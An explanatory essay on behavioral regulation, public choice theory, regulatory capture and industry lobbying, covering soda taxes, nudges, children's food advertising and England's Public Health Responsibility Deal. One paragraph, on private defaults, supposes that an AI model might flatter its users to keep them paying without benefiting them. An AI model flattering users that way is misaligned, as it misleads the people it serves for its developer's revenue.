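# Political incentives, interest groups and the capture of behavioral regulation

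## What is behavioral regulation, and who decides it?

Behavioral regulation is public policy that governments justify with evidence that people make predictable mistakes in their own affairs. Calorie labels, automatic enrollment in pension plans, cigarette taxes and compulsory retirement saving can all be behavioral regulation, depending on how the government justifies them. A cigarette tax qualifies when the government defends it as a way to help smokers who, by their own standards, care too little about their future health. If the government instead imposes the tax to raise money, or to make up for the harm smoke does to bystanders, it is ordinary tax policy.

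For well over half a century, economists judged policies on the assumption that people's choices reveal what is best for them. Psychologists and economists have since collected much evidence against this. People choose differently when the wording of a question changes, put off decisions they mean to make, and give the present more weight than they later think wise. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) noted in *Behavioral Public Economics* that Britain, the United States, Australia and Singapore had set up behavioral insights teams, often called nudge units, to turn such findings into policy.

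Behavioral welfare economists ask which policy would serve people best, given the mistakes people make. Public choice economists ask which policy voters, politicians and officials will actually adopt, assuming they pursue their own interests as buyers and sellers do.

### From labels to bans

Paternalism means interfering with or steering a person's choices for that person's own good. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is a standard example, since it mainly protects the rider.

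A paternalist does not have to force anyone. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) imagined the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the dishes affects what people eat. She has to put the food in some order. She could arrange it at random, to make her customers as obese as possible, or in the way she thinks will leave them best off. Thaler and Sunstein doubted that anyone would defend the first two. If she puts the fruit before the desserts, she has nudged her customers. A nudge is a change in how choices are presented that steers people without forbidding options or changing prices much.

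Many nudges work through the default, the outcome a person gets by doing nothing. In most American workplace savings plans of the time, known as 401(k) plans, new employees were not enrolled unless they signed up. Thaler and Sunstein cited research in which automatic enrollment, which includes employees unless they opt out, raised initial enrollment from 49 percent to 86 percent. Part of that gain came from employees joining sooner, because most eventually join under either rule when employers match contributions. An employer must still have some enrollment rule, and a savings rate of zero is no more natural than any other. Even requiring everyone to choose imposes a decision on employees who would rather not make one.

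An internality is a cost that people impose on themselves and fail to count when they choose. If someone eats a bag of potato chips every evening and gives little thought to what the habit will do to her health in twenty years, the harm to her health is an internality. The word is modeled on "externality", the economist's term for a cost that falls on other people, such as smoke from a factory.

Policies aimed at mistakes like hers range from mild to severe. She can read a calorie label or ignore it. She can opt out of a default by filling out a form or clicking a button, and she can still get dessert by walking to a counter in a separate part of the cafeteria. A tax raises the price of the chips but leaves them on the shelf. The most severe policies, mandates and bans, remove an option altogether, such as riding in a car without a seat belt or swimming at a public beach when no lifeguard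 is on duty.

In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein sorts the people who argue about this range of policies into three camps. Coercive paternalists think the evidence of human error greatly strengthens the case for mandates and bans. Libertarian paternalists, Sunstein among them, prefer warnings, reminders and defaults that leave people free to refuse. Antipaternalists would at most teach people to choose better, for instance through courses in statistics or personal finance. The camps overlap, since Sunstein accepts some bans and an antipaternalist may welcome an allergy warning. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who criticize the reliance on nudges, instead divide the range into "i-frame" policies, which try to change individuals, and "s-frame" policies, which change the system of rules, prices and institutions.

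### The planner's problem

Standard welfare economics uses people's choices to judge which of these policies leaves them better off. Bernheim and Taubinsky set out the three premises behind this approach: each person is the best judge of her own well-being, she judges by one coherent and stable set of preferences, and she chooses accordingly. An economist can infer welfare directly from behavior if all three hold, but if they fail, a purchase no longer proves that the buyer is better off.

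Behavioral economists mostly try to repair the method. They look for the choices a person makes when she understands her options, treat these as her corrected preferences, and discard the choices she makes while confused or misinformed. When a person has made few informed choices, they can use those of well-informed people who resemble her in other respects. But medical experts, for example, may differ from ordinary patients in what they want as well as in what they know, and Bernheim and Taubinsky mention the possibility that medical training causes hypochondria.

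Deciding which choices to discard can be hard. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a woman, Norma, who in the morning prefers salad for lunch because it is healthy, and at noon prefers pizza because it tastes better. Many economists call the noon choice a mistake caused by "present bias". But Norma could instead be overthinking her life in the morning and seeing clearly at noon, and her choices don't show which explanation is right. An economist who doesn't take sides can rank only some of the options. Suppose that Norma would be indifferent between the two meals if the pizza came with an extra 74 cents in the morning, or if the salad came with an extra 49 cents at noon. Then at both times she prefers salad plus 50 cents to plain pizza, and pizza plus 75 cents to plain salad, but the economist can't rank plain pizza against plain salad. Bernheim and Taubinsky suspect that some economists favor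 the morning choice out of "type-A paternalism", the habit among successful workaholics of pressing their own values on everyone else.

Once the planner has settled what counts as a mistake, the policy problem has a neat solution. Suppose that each extra bag of chips brings health costs worth $1 later on, and that the buyer gives later costs only 70 percent of the weight she herself would think right. She counts 70 cents and leaves out 30. The internality is 30 cents a bag, and so is the best tax:

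*t\** = *γ*

Here *t\** is the corrective tax per unit and *γ* (gamma) is the uncounted cost per unit. To see why, we can start with no tax and raise it a cent at a time. Buyers pay more, but in the simple model the government returns the revenue to them, so that part cancels out. The remaining effect comes from the bags people stop buying. Each one spares a buyer 30 cents of harm she had overlooked and costs the treasury the tax it would have collected on that bag. Raising the tax is therefore worthwhile only until it reaches 30 cents.

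A tax also falls on buyers who weigh their health costs correctly. When buyers differ, *γ* becomes an average that weights each buyer by how much she cuts back when the price rises. If the buyers who weigh their health costs correctly account for half of the fall in purchases, the best tax on the chips drops to 15 cents. The simple formula also leaves out the concern that taxes on cigarettes or sugary drinks take a larger share of income from the poor, and economists have built fuller versions that include it. All of these versions depend on the earlier judgment about mistakes. Someone who considers the buyer's taste for the present an ordinary preference will set her internality at zero, which makes the corrective tax zero.

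In welfare economics, an imagined policymaker called the benevolent social planner makes these calculations. The planner knows what is best for people and wants only that. Public choice economists object that no government consists of such people, and behavioral economists do not claim otherwise. Bernheim and Taubinsky write that economists are rarely free to design policy for consumers' benefit and usually follow instructions from officials, whose aims may include "maximizing the odds of reelection".

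### Voters, politicians, agencies and organized interests

In a democracy, at least four groups of people shape a policy such as a tax on sugary drinks. Voters choose the politicians, politicians pass the law, and agency officials write the detailed rules and enforce them. Organized interests, such as drink makers, shopkeepers and health charities, try to persuade all the others. Schnellenbach and Schubert (2014), in *Behavioral Political Economy*, describe the founding rule of the economic study of politics as the requirement that economists assume the same motives in government as in the marketplace.

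Downs (1957) applied that rule to politicians in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*. A coal miner supplies other people with fuel, but he digs to earn a living. Downs argued that parties likewise may supply good government, but they "formulate policies and serve interest groups in order to gain office". Whether the public benefits depends on how parties compete for votes, just as in a market it depends on how firms compete.

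That competition works less well when voters know little, and Downs thought that most voters have good reason to know little. Suppose the better of two policies is worth $100 to a voter and her ballot has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. Her expected gain from voting correctly is a hundredth of a cent, too little to justify a minute of reading. Economists call her choice not to study the matter rational ignorance. In his book of the same year, quoted in OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections*, Downs wrote that for many citizens "rational behavior excludes any investment whatever in political information per se". Such ignorance lets persuaders influence voters by giving them true facts, but only the favorable ones. People who can afford to do this have more influence than their single vote gives them, and Downs concluded that a government seeking reelection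 has to take account of them.

*Collective action* (Olson, 2008), a summary of work Olson began in the 1960s, explains why large groups have trouble funding lobbying. Farmers may all gain from a tariff on imported crops, but each gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the farm lobby. His dues alone are unlikely to decide the outcome, so a self-interested farmer doesn't pay. This temptation is weaker in smaller groups. One of two equal firms in an industry collects half the benefit of any lobbying it pays for, while one person in a million collects a millionth. Large groups do sometimes organize, but Olson found that they regularly rely on benefits or penalties reserved for individuals, such as the insurance and journals that a medical association offers its members. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed seldom have such incentives to organize.

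A policy with concentrated benefits and diffuse costs can therefore survive even when its costs exceed its benefits. The oil import quotas of the 1960s added $5 billion or more a year to what Americans paid for petroleum products, according to Stigler in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Spread over some 200 million Americans, that was about $25 each, too little for most of them to notice, let alone organize against. The refiners who held the quotas had a strong reason to follow the policy closely because the benefits went to them.

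Winning prizes of this sort also takes resources. Rent-seeking means spending resources to obtain gains through political favor instead of production, where "rent" is economists' term for income above what a competitive market would pay. Gordon Tullock described the mechanism in 1967. Econlib's *Transfers Rather Than Transactions* illustrates it with a theft from a parked car, in which the stolen cash only changes hands but the smashed window is a loss to everyone. Tullock (1971), in *The Cost of Transfers*, pointed out that people will invest both in getting such transfers and in preventing them, so victims use up resources as well as winners.

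Krueger later introduced the term "rent-seeking" in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). She described governments that allocated import licenses in proportion to the size of each firm's factory. A firm could then profit from building capacity it had no materials to use, because a larger factory qualified it for more licenses. She roughly estimated that the rents created by official controls in India in 1964, mostly through import licenses, were worth 7.3 percent of national income. How much of that value firms wasted in competing for the rents depends on how hard they competed, which she thought almost impossible to observe directly.

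Capture is the shaping of a policy or agency to serve an organized interest instead of the people it is meant to protect. The idea comes mainly from George Stigler's 1971 article, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there. He claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry can supply the votes and money a party needs, and in return the state can offer its power to coerce, which no private firm has. A 2021 ProMarket article attributes to Olson the next step in the argument, that a small group of producers usually wins because it organizes more easily than its scattered customers.

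Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for a truck that served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 for one that ran between stations and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where rail hauls were long, so the railroads had less to fear from trucks. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result fits a contest among several interests, including the public's concern for its roads, better than it fits one industry controlling the rules outright. Stigler admitted that his second test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers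 and pharmacists, gave weaker results.

Stigler applied the same reasoning to agencies. Economists often criticized the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated transport, for favoring the railroads. Stigler thought this made as much sense as criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. In his view, the commissioners would behave differently only if their political support came from elsewhere and their rewards no longer depended on pleasing the carriers.

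Stigler allowed for exceptions, including the heavy taxation of whiskey, a product that behavioral regulators also care about. Later economists have also softened his claim. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes Sam Peltzman's view that a regulation can do good on balance and still favor big firms. For example, American drug safety rules may protect patients while imposing costs that an established company can bear far more easily than a small rival. Capture is therefore a matter of degree, and evidence that an industry gained from a rule does not by itself prove that the public lost.

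Private companies, like governments, set defaults for other people. Thaler and Sunstein said from the start that their point applied to "both private and public actors", and this now includes the companies that train AI assistants. These developers decide how readily an assistant agrees with a user who changes no settings, when it warns her or refuses a request, and how it handles a political question. Some behavior has to be the default, just as some dish has to come first in a cafeteria. A developer may want to help its users and may have good evidence about their mistakes, but it also has to earn revenue, protect its reputation and satisfy governments. An assistant that flatters its users might please them and keep them paying without doing them any good.

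## If consumers make mistakes, why would governments make fewer?

Evidence that people drink too much soda does not show that legislators would set the right soda tax. Legislators can also make mistakes, and they have less reason to avoid them when the decision mostly affects what other people drink.

James Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on public choice, thought that economists misunderstood whom they were advising. In a 1977 paper excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), he credited the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell with noticing that most economists "talk as if they are advising a benevolent despot", which is another term for the benevolent social planner. Buchanan added that real governments include legislators who act partly for the voters and partly for themselves, and bureaucrats who carry out policies, including some of their own.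 A year earlier, he had called it wasteful to offer advice to "a nonexistent decision-maker", in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2019). His co-author Brennan (2015) wrote that Buchanan recognized from the start of his career that a market's failure does not show that a government can succeed.

In *The behavioural economist and the social planner*, Robert Sugden (2013) asks to whom welfare economists should address their advice. He objects that economists who rank policies impartially take a "view from nowhere", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and judge society as if they were a single mind that belongs to none of its members. His objection would hold even if every official had only good motives. Sugden would rather address individuals who are looking for arrangements that benefit all of them. An economist can tell the residents of a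 street that each of them would gain by sharing the cost of a drain, but she can't in the same way recommend a tax to protect them from their own taste for soda, because that advice has to go to someone with authority over them.

Cyril Hédoin replies that economists have more than these two options. In his model of public reasoning, which builds in respect for persons, they take a "view from everywhere". Some soda drinkers might also welcome a tax that helps them drink less, and an economist could recommend it to them without appealing to a planner. The official who receives the advice is also sometimes real. After writing about nudges, Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and his *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) proposed a working presumption for regulators. Buchanan's objection still applies to these officials, because they are not despots and may not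 be benevolent.

### Glaeser's model of error

Buchanan's criticism was mostly about motives. Edward Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, extended it to mistakes. He argued that false beliefs depend on incentives. Sellers and politicians spread more of them when the rewards are high and persuasion is easy, and people correct more of them when they gain more from being right.

Glaeser collected evidence that people think harder when more is at stake. In one experiment, people predicted more accurately when they earned five cents for each right answer. Customers without insurance search more for cheap drugs, and so do those who need a drug regularly. In politics, where a voter gains almost nothing by being right, 63 percent of Americans told pollsters in 1998 that their government spent more on foreign aid than on Medicare, the health program for older people, and only 27 percent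 gave the right answer. But higher stakes don't always help. In a study of conformity that Glaeser cites, higher stakes made people less likely to copy a group's wrong answer when the task was easy, but more likely when it was hard.

His model concerns an activity, such as smoking, that does people more harm than good. Some people know this, and the others underestimate the harm and engage in it. The government can take the decision away from everyone, which helps only if the official in charge is more likely to know the truth than they are.

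Let *L* be the loss to someone who smokes when she should not. She can pay to learn more, but each extra bit of certainty costs more than the last. Before looking into it, she thinks smoking is as likely to be good for her as bad. There is thus one chance in two that the truth will save her *L*, and she keeps learning until *K′*, the cost of a little more certainty, reaches half of *L*. An official does the same sum but gives her welfare only a fraction *β* of the weight she gives it herself. A voter choosing between a candidate who would allow smoking and one who would ban it has only a probability *q* of deciding the election. They stop learning at these points:

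Consumer: *K′* = ½*L*

Official: *K′* = ½*βL*

Voter: *K′* = ½*qL*

If *L* is $100, the consumer will pay up to 50 cents for one more percentage point of certainty. An official who cares about her a tenth as much as she cares about herself will pay up to 5 cents. A voter with a 5 percent chance of deciding the election will pay up to 2.5 cents, and Glaeser considers 5 percent a wild overestimate for most elections. Downs's rational ignorance therefore also applies to policies meant to correct consumers' ignorance.

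Elections have one advantage in the model. Suppose that each of many thousands of voters has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will almost certainly choose the right policy and protect the 40 percent who would have erred on their own. If the chance falls to 40 percent, the majority will almost certainly be wrong and will impose its mistake on everyone. Glaeser expects weak incentives to push voters toward this second case. The advantage also disappears when all voters make the same mistake, because the majority is then no more likely to be right than a single voter.

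How consumers and officials compare depends heavily on how many people the official decides for. Each smoker must learn about lung cancer separately, but an official can learn about it once for a million smokers. If she gave each of them even a thousandth of the weight they give themselves, she would have a thousand times any one smoker's reason to study the question. Glaeser admits that this could be a real advantage for government. He calls it the familiar argument for public information, which doesn't require the official to take the decision away from anyone.

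Sellers can also cause the errors. Suppose a cigarette maker earns $10 a year from each of ten million smokers. It has $100 million a year at stake whether it needs to reassure the smokers or the official who decides for them. Reassuring the smokers takes national advertising, while a few meetings and a commissioned study might be enough for the official. If persuasion costs more when there are more people to persuade, the company will cause more error in government than in the market.

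To support the assumption that officials cost less to persuade than consumers, Glaeser noted that the American health sector spent $209 million on lobbying in 2000, while one drug company, Pfizer, spent $2.96 billion on advertising in a single year. He acknowledged that these figures are totals, not the cost of changing one more mind. Low spending on lobbying could mean that officials are cheap to persuade, or that money buys little influence over them. The advertising figures also show that companies find it worthwhile to try to change consumers' beliefs. And in a divided government, a company has to persuade a legislature, an executive and sometimes a court, which makes influence more expensive.

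In these models, the gap between private and public decisions usually widens as people become easier to mislead or make larger mistakes. Glaeser concluded that evidence of human error should make economists warier of government. But he assumed that people err only because they hold false beliefs. More information will not help a smoker who knows the risks and cannot quit. Glaeser left such cases aside, arguing that self-control problems call for ways to help people bind themselves.

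### When the government persuades

Glaeser also had worries about nudges and other "soft" paternalism, mainly campaigns that work by changing beliefs. A frightening campaign against smoking reduces the pleasure of those who keep smoking, much as a tax does, but it raises no revenue for the government to return to them. It may also make beliefs less accurate, since surveys Glaeser cites found that most people already overestimated the risks of smoking.

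Voters can also see how high a cigarette tax is and limit it in advance, but it would be much harder for them to write a rule for when a health message has gone too far. Smokers have a reason to vote against politicians who tax them, which keeps the tax in check. But a successful campaign turns the public against smoking and makes the politician who leads it more popular, even if it exaggerates. It also makes smokers look weak or inconsiderate to their neighbors. Glaeser made the same complaint about politicians whose stories of welfare cheats may have encouraged some people to work but also taught the better-off to despise the poor. He also thought that warnings prepare the public for taxes and bans.

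A government that gets good at persuasion can use the skill for other purposes. Glaeser imagined a campaign for retirement saving that warns of inflation and hints that the opposition party would cause it. He also cited a real case, in which the US Department of Education used part of its publicity budget for a schools law to pay Armstrong Williams, a newspaper columnist who regularly praised the president's devotion to education.

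These worries apply much more to fear campaigns than to defaults. An employer who automatically enrolls new staff in a pension plan shames nobody, and anyone can read the plan's rules. Glaeser argued only that academics should not rush to endorse soft paternalism, not that it is worse than taxes and bans. He also counted the halving of cigarette smoking per person since the 1960s as a success, especially for the softer measures. As counterexamples, he cited Prohibition, the persecution of homosexuals and the argument that slavery protected the enslaved. These examples show that governments have used paternalist arguments for terrible ends, but because he chose them to make that point, we can't infer from them how often paternalism fails.

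### Biased officials

In 1985, Brennan and Buchanan restated the founding rule of public choice, that economists should assume people behave the same way in politics as in markets unless they can explain why they would differ. Behavioral public choice applies this rule to mistakes as well as motives, and assumes that voters and officials have the biases that psychologists find in consumers.

Schnellenbach and Schubert, who call the field behavioral political economy, think behavioral economists repeat an old error when they assume, as they often do, that buyers are biased but officials are not. Earlier welfare economists made the same exception for officials when they assumed that people were selfish. Schnellenbach and Schubert expect biases to matter at least as much in politics as in markets, because people in politics get weaker and less direct feedback. A shopper who buys bad coffee tastes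 it the next morning, but a voter who backs a bad farm policy may never connect it with her grocery bill. Joseph Schumpeter complained in 1942 that the typical citizen puts less effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge.

The survey also contains evidence against too bleak a view. By Downs's reasoning, a purely self-interested person would not vote, yet millions of people do. Many explanations appeal to a sense of duty, which might also lead voters to read up on the issues. But voting takes an hour or so, while judging a pension reform could take weeks. One economist in the survey, Gebhard Kirchgässner, argues that people behave morally in elections partly because it takes so little effort. If so, duty would do less to make them study the issues than to make them vote.

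In *Time for behavioral political economy*, Niclas Berggren (2011) counted how often behavioral economists considered policymakers' own cognitive limits. He went through 8,104 articles that ten leading economics journals published from 2000 to 2009 and found 323 about limited rationality or self-control. Of these, 67 (20.7 percent) proposed some paternalist policy. Sixty-four of the 67 (95.5 percent) contained no analysis of policymakers' cognitive ability. Two treated policymakers as limited in the same way as everyone else, and one gave reasons for treating them differently.

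Berggren defined proposals broadly. Only 16 of the 67 recommendations were strong and explicit, and some were addressed to companies, although 81.2 percent of the articles with a recommendation directed it at least partly to government. He looked only for analysis of thinking errors, so his count does not measure how many authors considered officials' self-interest. An economist who writes about savings plans may reasonably leave politics to a colleague. The count shows a gap in the research, but the recommendations could still be right.

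Berggren also set out conditions for government paternalism to succeed: there must be no private remedy, and politics must be free of both bad incentives and cognitive limitations. No real government could fully meet these conditions. The economist Bryan Caplan praised the scheme in *Biased Behavioral Econ*, a post on Bet On It, but called the part about policymakers' cognition overstated. Berggren said that the conditions can hold to varying degrees. A government that misjudges some risks can still help consumers who misjudge more of them.

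In *The Political Economy of Paternalist Policymaking*, a chapter of their book *Escaping Paternalism*, Rizzo and Whitman (2019) argued that ignorant voters, self-interested bureaucrats and organized interests would distort paternalist policies even if behavioral economists were right about consumers. They added that officials' own biases could make the results worse. Action bias is the urge to do something whether or not it works. Present bias could lead politicians to favor a new policy because they get credit for it at once, while its side effects may appear years later.

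Rizzo and Whitman's appeal to policymakers' biases seems inconsistent, because elsewhere in their book they doubt that many of these biases are real. In passages quoted in Bet On It's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, they reply that behavioral economists who believe in the biases must accept that policymakers have them as well as consumers. Anyone who argues that the biases are too mild to harm policy also weakens the case for correcting consumers. They add that an overoptimistic investor mostly risks her own money, while an overoptimistic legislator puts the whole population at risk.

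Rizzo and Whitman's case studies are mainly about interests. When health authorities lowered the weight thresholds for calling someone overweight or obese, more than 35 million additional Americans qualified. The group behind an influential report that recommended the change got most of its money from the makers of two weight-loss drugs. Rizzo and Whitman admit that they are guessing when they connect the money to the recommendation. They also compare the US government's food pyramid, a dietary guide, with an earlier draft by its experts. The draft recommended five to nine servings of fruit and vegetables, but the published version recommended two or three. Servings of bread and cereal rose from three or four to between six and eleven. This is good evidence that something other than the experts' advice shaped the guide, but weaker evidence that officials' biases did.

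### How a soda lobby could weaken a tax

Lobbying can change a policy even when everyone involved understands the facts. The following example uses invented numbers and simplifies a model by the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, in which a government cares about both public welfare and political contributions.

Suppose people buy a billion bottles of soda a year. Each bottle does $0.30 of harm that the buyer fails to count, and earns the industry $0.10 of profit. The government can tax soda at $0.30 a bottle, which cuts sales by 15 percent, or require a nudge, such as a warning label, which cuts them by 2 percent.

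| | Tax of $0.30 | Nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in sales | 150 million bottles | 20 million bottles |
| Uncounted harm avoided | $45 million | $6 million |
| Enjoyment given up | $22.5 million | $0.4 million |
| Consumers' corrected gain | $22.5 million | $5.6 million |
| Profit lost | $15 million | $2 million |

The enjoyment figures follow from linear demand, so each extra cent of tax cuts sales by the same number of bottles. Buyers who give up a bottle because of the tax valued it at between $0 and $0.30 above its price, or $0.15 on average. Across 150 million bottles, that makes $22.5 million. A $0.04 tax would have cut sales by 2 percent, so the bottles that the nudge removes were worth an average of $0.02 above their price.

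The industry loses $13 million less under the nudge than under the tax, and would therefore contribute up to $13 million to get the nudge instead. Assume that the government chooses the policy with the highest value of

*a* × consumers' corrected gain + contributions

where *a* is the amount in contributions that it would give up for one more dollar of public welfare. The tax wins only if

*a* × 22.5 > *a* × 5.6 + 13

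which requires *a* to be greater than 13/16.9, or about 0.77. Suppose that *a* is 0.5. The government then needs a little over $8.45 million to accept the nudge, and the industry gladly pays, since it saves $13 million. Consumers lose $16.9 million that the tax would have brought them. If *a* is below about 0.36, the industry will pay to block the nudge as well.

The example assumes that the profit per bottle stays fixed, that the government returns the tax revenue to consumers, and that public welfare excludes profits. It also assumes that the nudge deters the buyers who care least about their soda and makes nobody else feel worse. If profits counted, the tax would be only $3.9 million better for the public than the nudge, and *a* would have to be above 3.3 for the tax to win. The drinkers make no contributions in the example, as we would expect from Olson's work on large groups, but a well-funded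 health charity could push the result the other way.

Even the government that takes the money leaves consumers $5.6 million better off than doing nothing would, but lobbying has made it do too little for them. Caplan raises a similar case in his review of Rizzo and Whitman's book. On the usual account of the American opioid crisis, drug companies lobbied against rules that would have saved many lives. If that account is right, public choice explains why there was too little paternalism in that case.

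### What defenders of behavioral regulation reply

Sunstein accepts much of the premise. He has written that each individual bias has "an accompanying bias in the public sphere", but he concludes only that governments should use nudges with caution (reported in Christian Schubert's *Exploring the (behavioural) political economy of nudging*, 2017). He and Thaler even use the objection to argue for nudging. If officials are selfish or mistaken, people can opt out of a bad nudge but not a ban.

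The freedom to opt out protects people who notice a bad default and care enough to change it, but the inertia that makes defaults effective keeps other people in bad ones. Schubert suggests that officials may even prefer nudges that exploit biases to those that teach people to overcome them, because officials can use the remaining biases to steer people later. He offers this as a hypothesis about what a rational politician would do and does not show that politicians do it.

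Another reply is that experts may err less than consumers. Berggren calls this a reasonable possibility, provided that economists state and defend the assumption, preferably with evidence. This possibility also points to a weakness in Glaeser's account of persuasion, in which a company's costs depend on how many people it has to convince and not on how much they know. A toxicologist may be harder to mislead about a food additive than a million shoppers. But expertise does not guarantee the right motives, and the experts who drafted the food pyramid did not control the version the government published.

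If biased voters and officials are unfit to regulate soda, they may be equally unfit to regulate factory smoke or run a court system, yet few critics of paternalism want governments to stop doing either. Critics can partly answer this objection by pointing out that a factory owner gains by polluting other people's air and has little reason to stop on his own, whereas a soda drinker bears the harm herself and has some reason to change. The case for leaving people alone is therefore stronger for soda than for smoke. Caplan warns that if officials can't know what is good for people, and so can't detect the harm people do to themselves, they may not be able to measure the harm people do to others either.

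Defenders of regulation can also apply Brennan and Buchanan's rule to their critics. An introduction to public choice on Econlib criticizes the "lazy habit" of finding a market failure and assuming that a competent, benevolent government will fix it, but it would be just as lazy to find a government failure and assume that the market does better. Berggren asks for a comparison of markets and governments as they really are, and the answer may differ from one decision to the next. Someone who buys lunch every day soon learns which meals leave her hungry, and an official has little to teach her. A worker who saves too little at 30 may not find out until she is 65, when she cannot choose again. Glaeser's point that people learn from experience applies much less to her, although a politician facing reelection in two years has little reason to think about her retirement either.

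## Do food, alcohol and tobacco companies prefer nudges to binding rules?

In the invented soda example, the industry paid for a warning label because a tax would have cost it far more. Chater and Loewenstein argue in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023) that real companies have long acted similarly, with unwitting help from behavioral scientists. The two had done most of their policy research on ways to help individuals, and they now think this was a mistake.

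Chater and Loewenstein's account has five steps. Companies that profit from the existing rules tell the public that a problem such as obesity is a matter of individual responsibility (the "i-frame"), and that people need help to exercise it. Behavioral scientists, who study individual weakness, look for ways to correct it. Politicians and the public start to hope that nudges, information and small incentives can cheaply replace taxes and regulation. These mild measures then disappoint, and they draw attention and effort away from larger reforms. Meanwhile the companies spend heavily on lobbying, media campaigns, think tanks and sponsored research to keep the system of rules (the "s-frame") as it is.

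Obesity is one of Chater and Loewenstein's main cases. Researchers often blame it on present bias, because the pleasure of eating is immediate and illnesses such as diabetes come later. But obesity has changed over time and differs between places, and Chater and Loewenstein know of no evidence that present bias has varied in the same way. Migrants often take on the obesity levels of their new home. This is a good argument that something other than willpower explains the increase. It doesn't rule out present bias as part of the cause, because the same weakness for sugar does more damage once sugar is cheap and everywhere. Chater and Loewenstein accept this, and describe food companies that design products to exploit that weakness.

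Measures aimed at individuals have had little success against obesity. Changes to how people order food had small effects, people who were paid to lose weight regained it when the payments stopped, and payments for going to the gym produced more visits but no demonstrated weight loss. In 2003 President George W. Bush was still promoting "exercise and good dieting" as the way to reverse the rise in obesity. Meanwhile, the food industry lobbied on laws and regulations. Chater and Loewenstein use Olson's work on groups to explain why the industry lobbies and dieters don't. A dieter will spend a great deal on losing weight, but nothing she spends on food policy will noticeably change it. They make a similar argument about retirement saving.

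Companies lobby against costly rules, and Chater and Loewenstein claim that they also promote help for individuals as a way of avoiding such rules. If so, companies might favor nudges because they leave responsibility with the customer, or they might favor any measure, binding or not, that barely affects sales. To tell these explanations apart, we need cases in which a mild measure threatens sales or a binding rule does not.

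### The fight over children's advertising

In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission, the American agency that polices unfair and deceptive advertising, proposed limits on television advertising to children. Westen (2006), who had led the plan's development, described it in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. The commission would ban all advertising to children too young to understand that ads are meant to sell them something. For children of about eight to eleven, it would ban ads for the sugary foods most harmful to teeth. Makers of other sugary products, such as soft drinks, could still advertise to older children but would have to pay for nutritional messages, either in their ads or in separate counter-ads.

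The nutritional messages were close to a nudge, but the industries fought the whole package. Cereal, sugar, candy, toy and broadcasting companies opposed it, as did farmers who grew wheat for sugared cereals. Together they raised $16 million, a quarter of the commission's budget. Cigarette makers joined in because they expected to be next. Westen came to think that the commission should have made its proposals one at a time, since bundling them united every potential opponent. Because of the bundling, we also can't tell from this episode how hard the companies would have fought the messages alone.

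The commission's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had expected few politicians to side with junk food advertisers against children. In his lecture *Stoning the National Nanny*, Pertschuk (1981) blamed much of the defeat on a *Washington Post* editorial warning that the plan would turn the agency into "a great national nanny". The debate moved from what advertisers did to children to whether the government was usurping the role of parents. He compared this with the car industry, which had blamed deaths on "the nut behind the wheel" for years, until Ralph Nader persuaded the public to look at the design of the car.

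Congress passed a law in 1980 that barred the commission from basing the rule on a finding that the ads were unfair, and the commission gave up in 1981. Westen thought the reasons were mainly political, but admitted that his staff had failed to draft a workable rule. Very young children made up half the audience of only one program, *Captain Kangaroo*. A threshold low enough to cover Saturday morning television would have banned ads on programs whose viewers were mostly older. Dried fruit and potato chips were found to be worse for teeth than many candies. The staff also couldn't show that soft drink ads changed children's long-term attitudes to nutrition, so they had to abandon the mildest proposal too.

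Beales (2004), in *Competition, Advertising, and Health Claims*, gives these problems more weight. Beales, who had worked on the rule as a new staff economist, points out that three of the commissioners who opened the proceeding also voted to close it. But Congress had taken away much of their authority by then, so we can't tell from their votes which reason mattered more.

Opponents of regulation still cite the episode, which Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) calls "a cautionary tale of regulatory hubris". The United States still relies largely on the industry to regulate itself, according to the National Food Museum's *Global Action, US Inaction*. In 2025, Norway banned the marketing of unhealthy food to anyone under 18. Britain restricted ads for unhealthy food around children's television programs between 2007 and 2009. In January 2026, after several delays, it banned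 such ads on television before 9 p.m. and in paid online advertising at any hour, exempting ads that show a brand but no unhealthy product.

### Pledges that companies were already keeping

In 2011 the British government invited companies to help write public health measures. Under the Public Health Responsibility Deal, companies, charities and public bodies in England signed voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, promised "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation".

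*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) compiled the results of an independent evaluation. Sixteen of the 21 members of the deal's steering group came from major industries, as did 11 of the 15 members of its alcohol network, including the chair. Partners in every network preferred to inform and educate consumers. The alcohol pledges, for example, included a promise to put unit counts, official drinking guidelines and a pregnancy warning on 80 percent of products by the end of 2013. Six health bodies, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign. According to *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*, they objected to weak measures that suited the industry and to the lack of a clear penalty for breaking a promise.

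Most of the promised actions were already under way. One participant told Knai and colleagues that "the pledges we took were ones we were already delivering". The researchers judged that the deal had probably brought about only 11 percent of the alcohol actions and might have encouraged 26 percent of the food actions. The figures were 15 percent for exercise and 7 percent for health at work.

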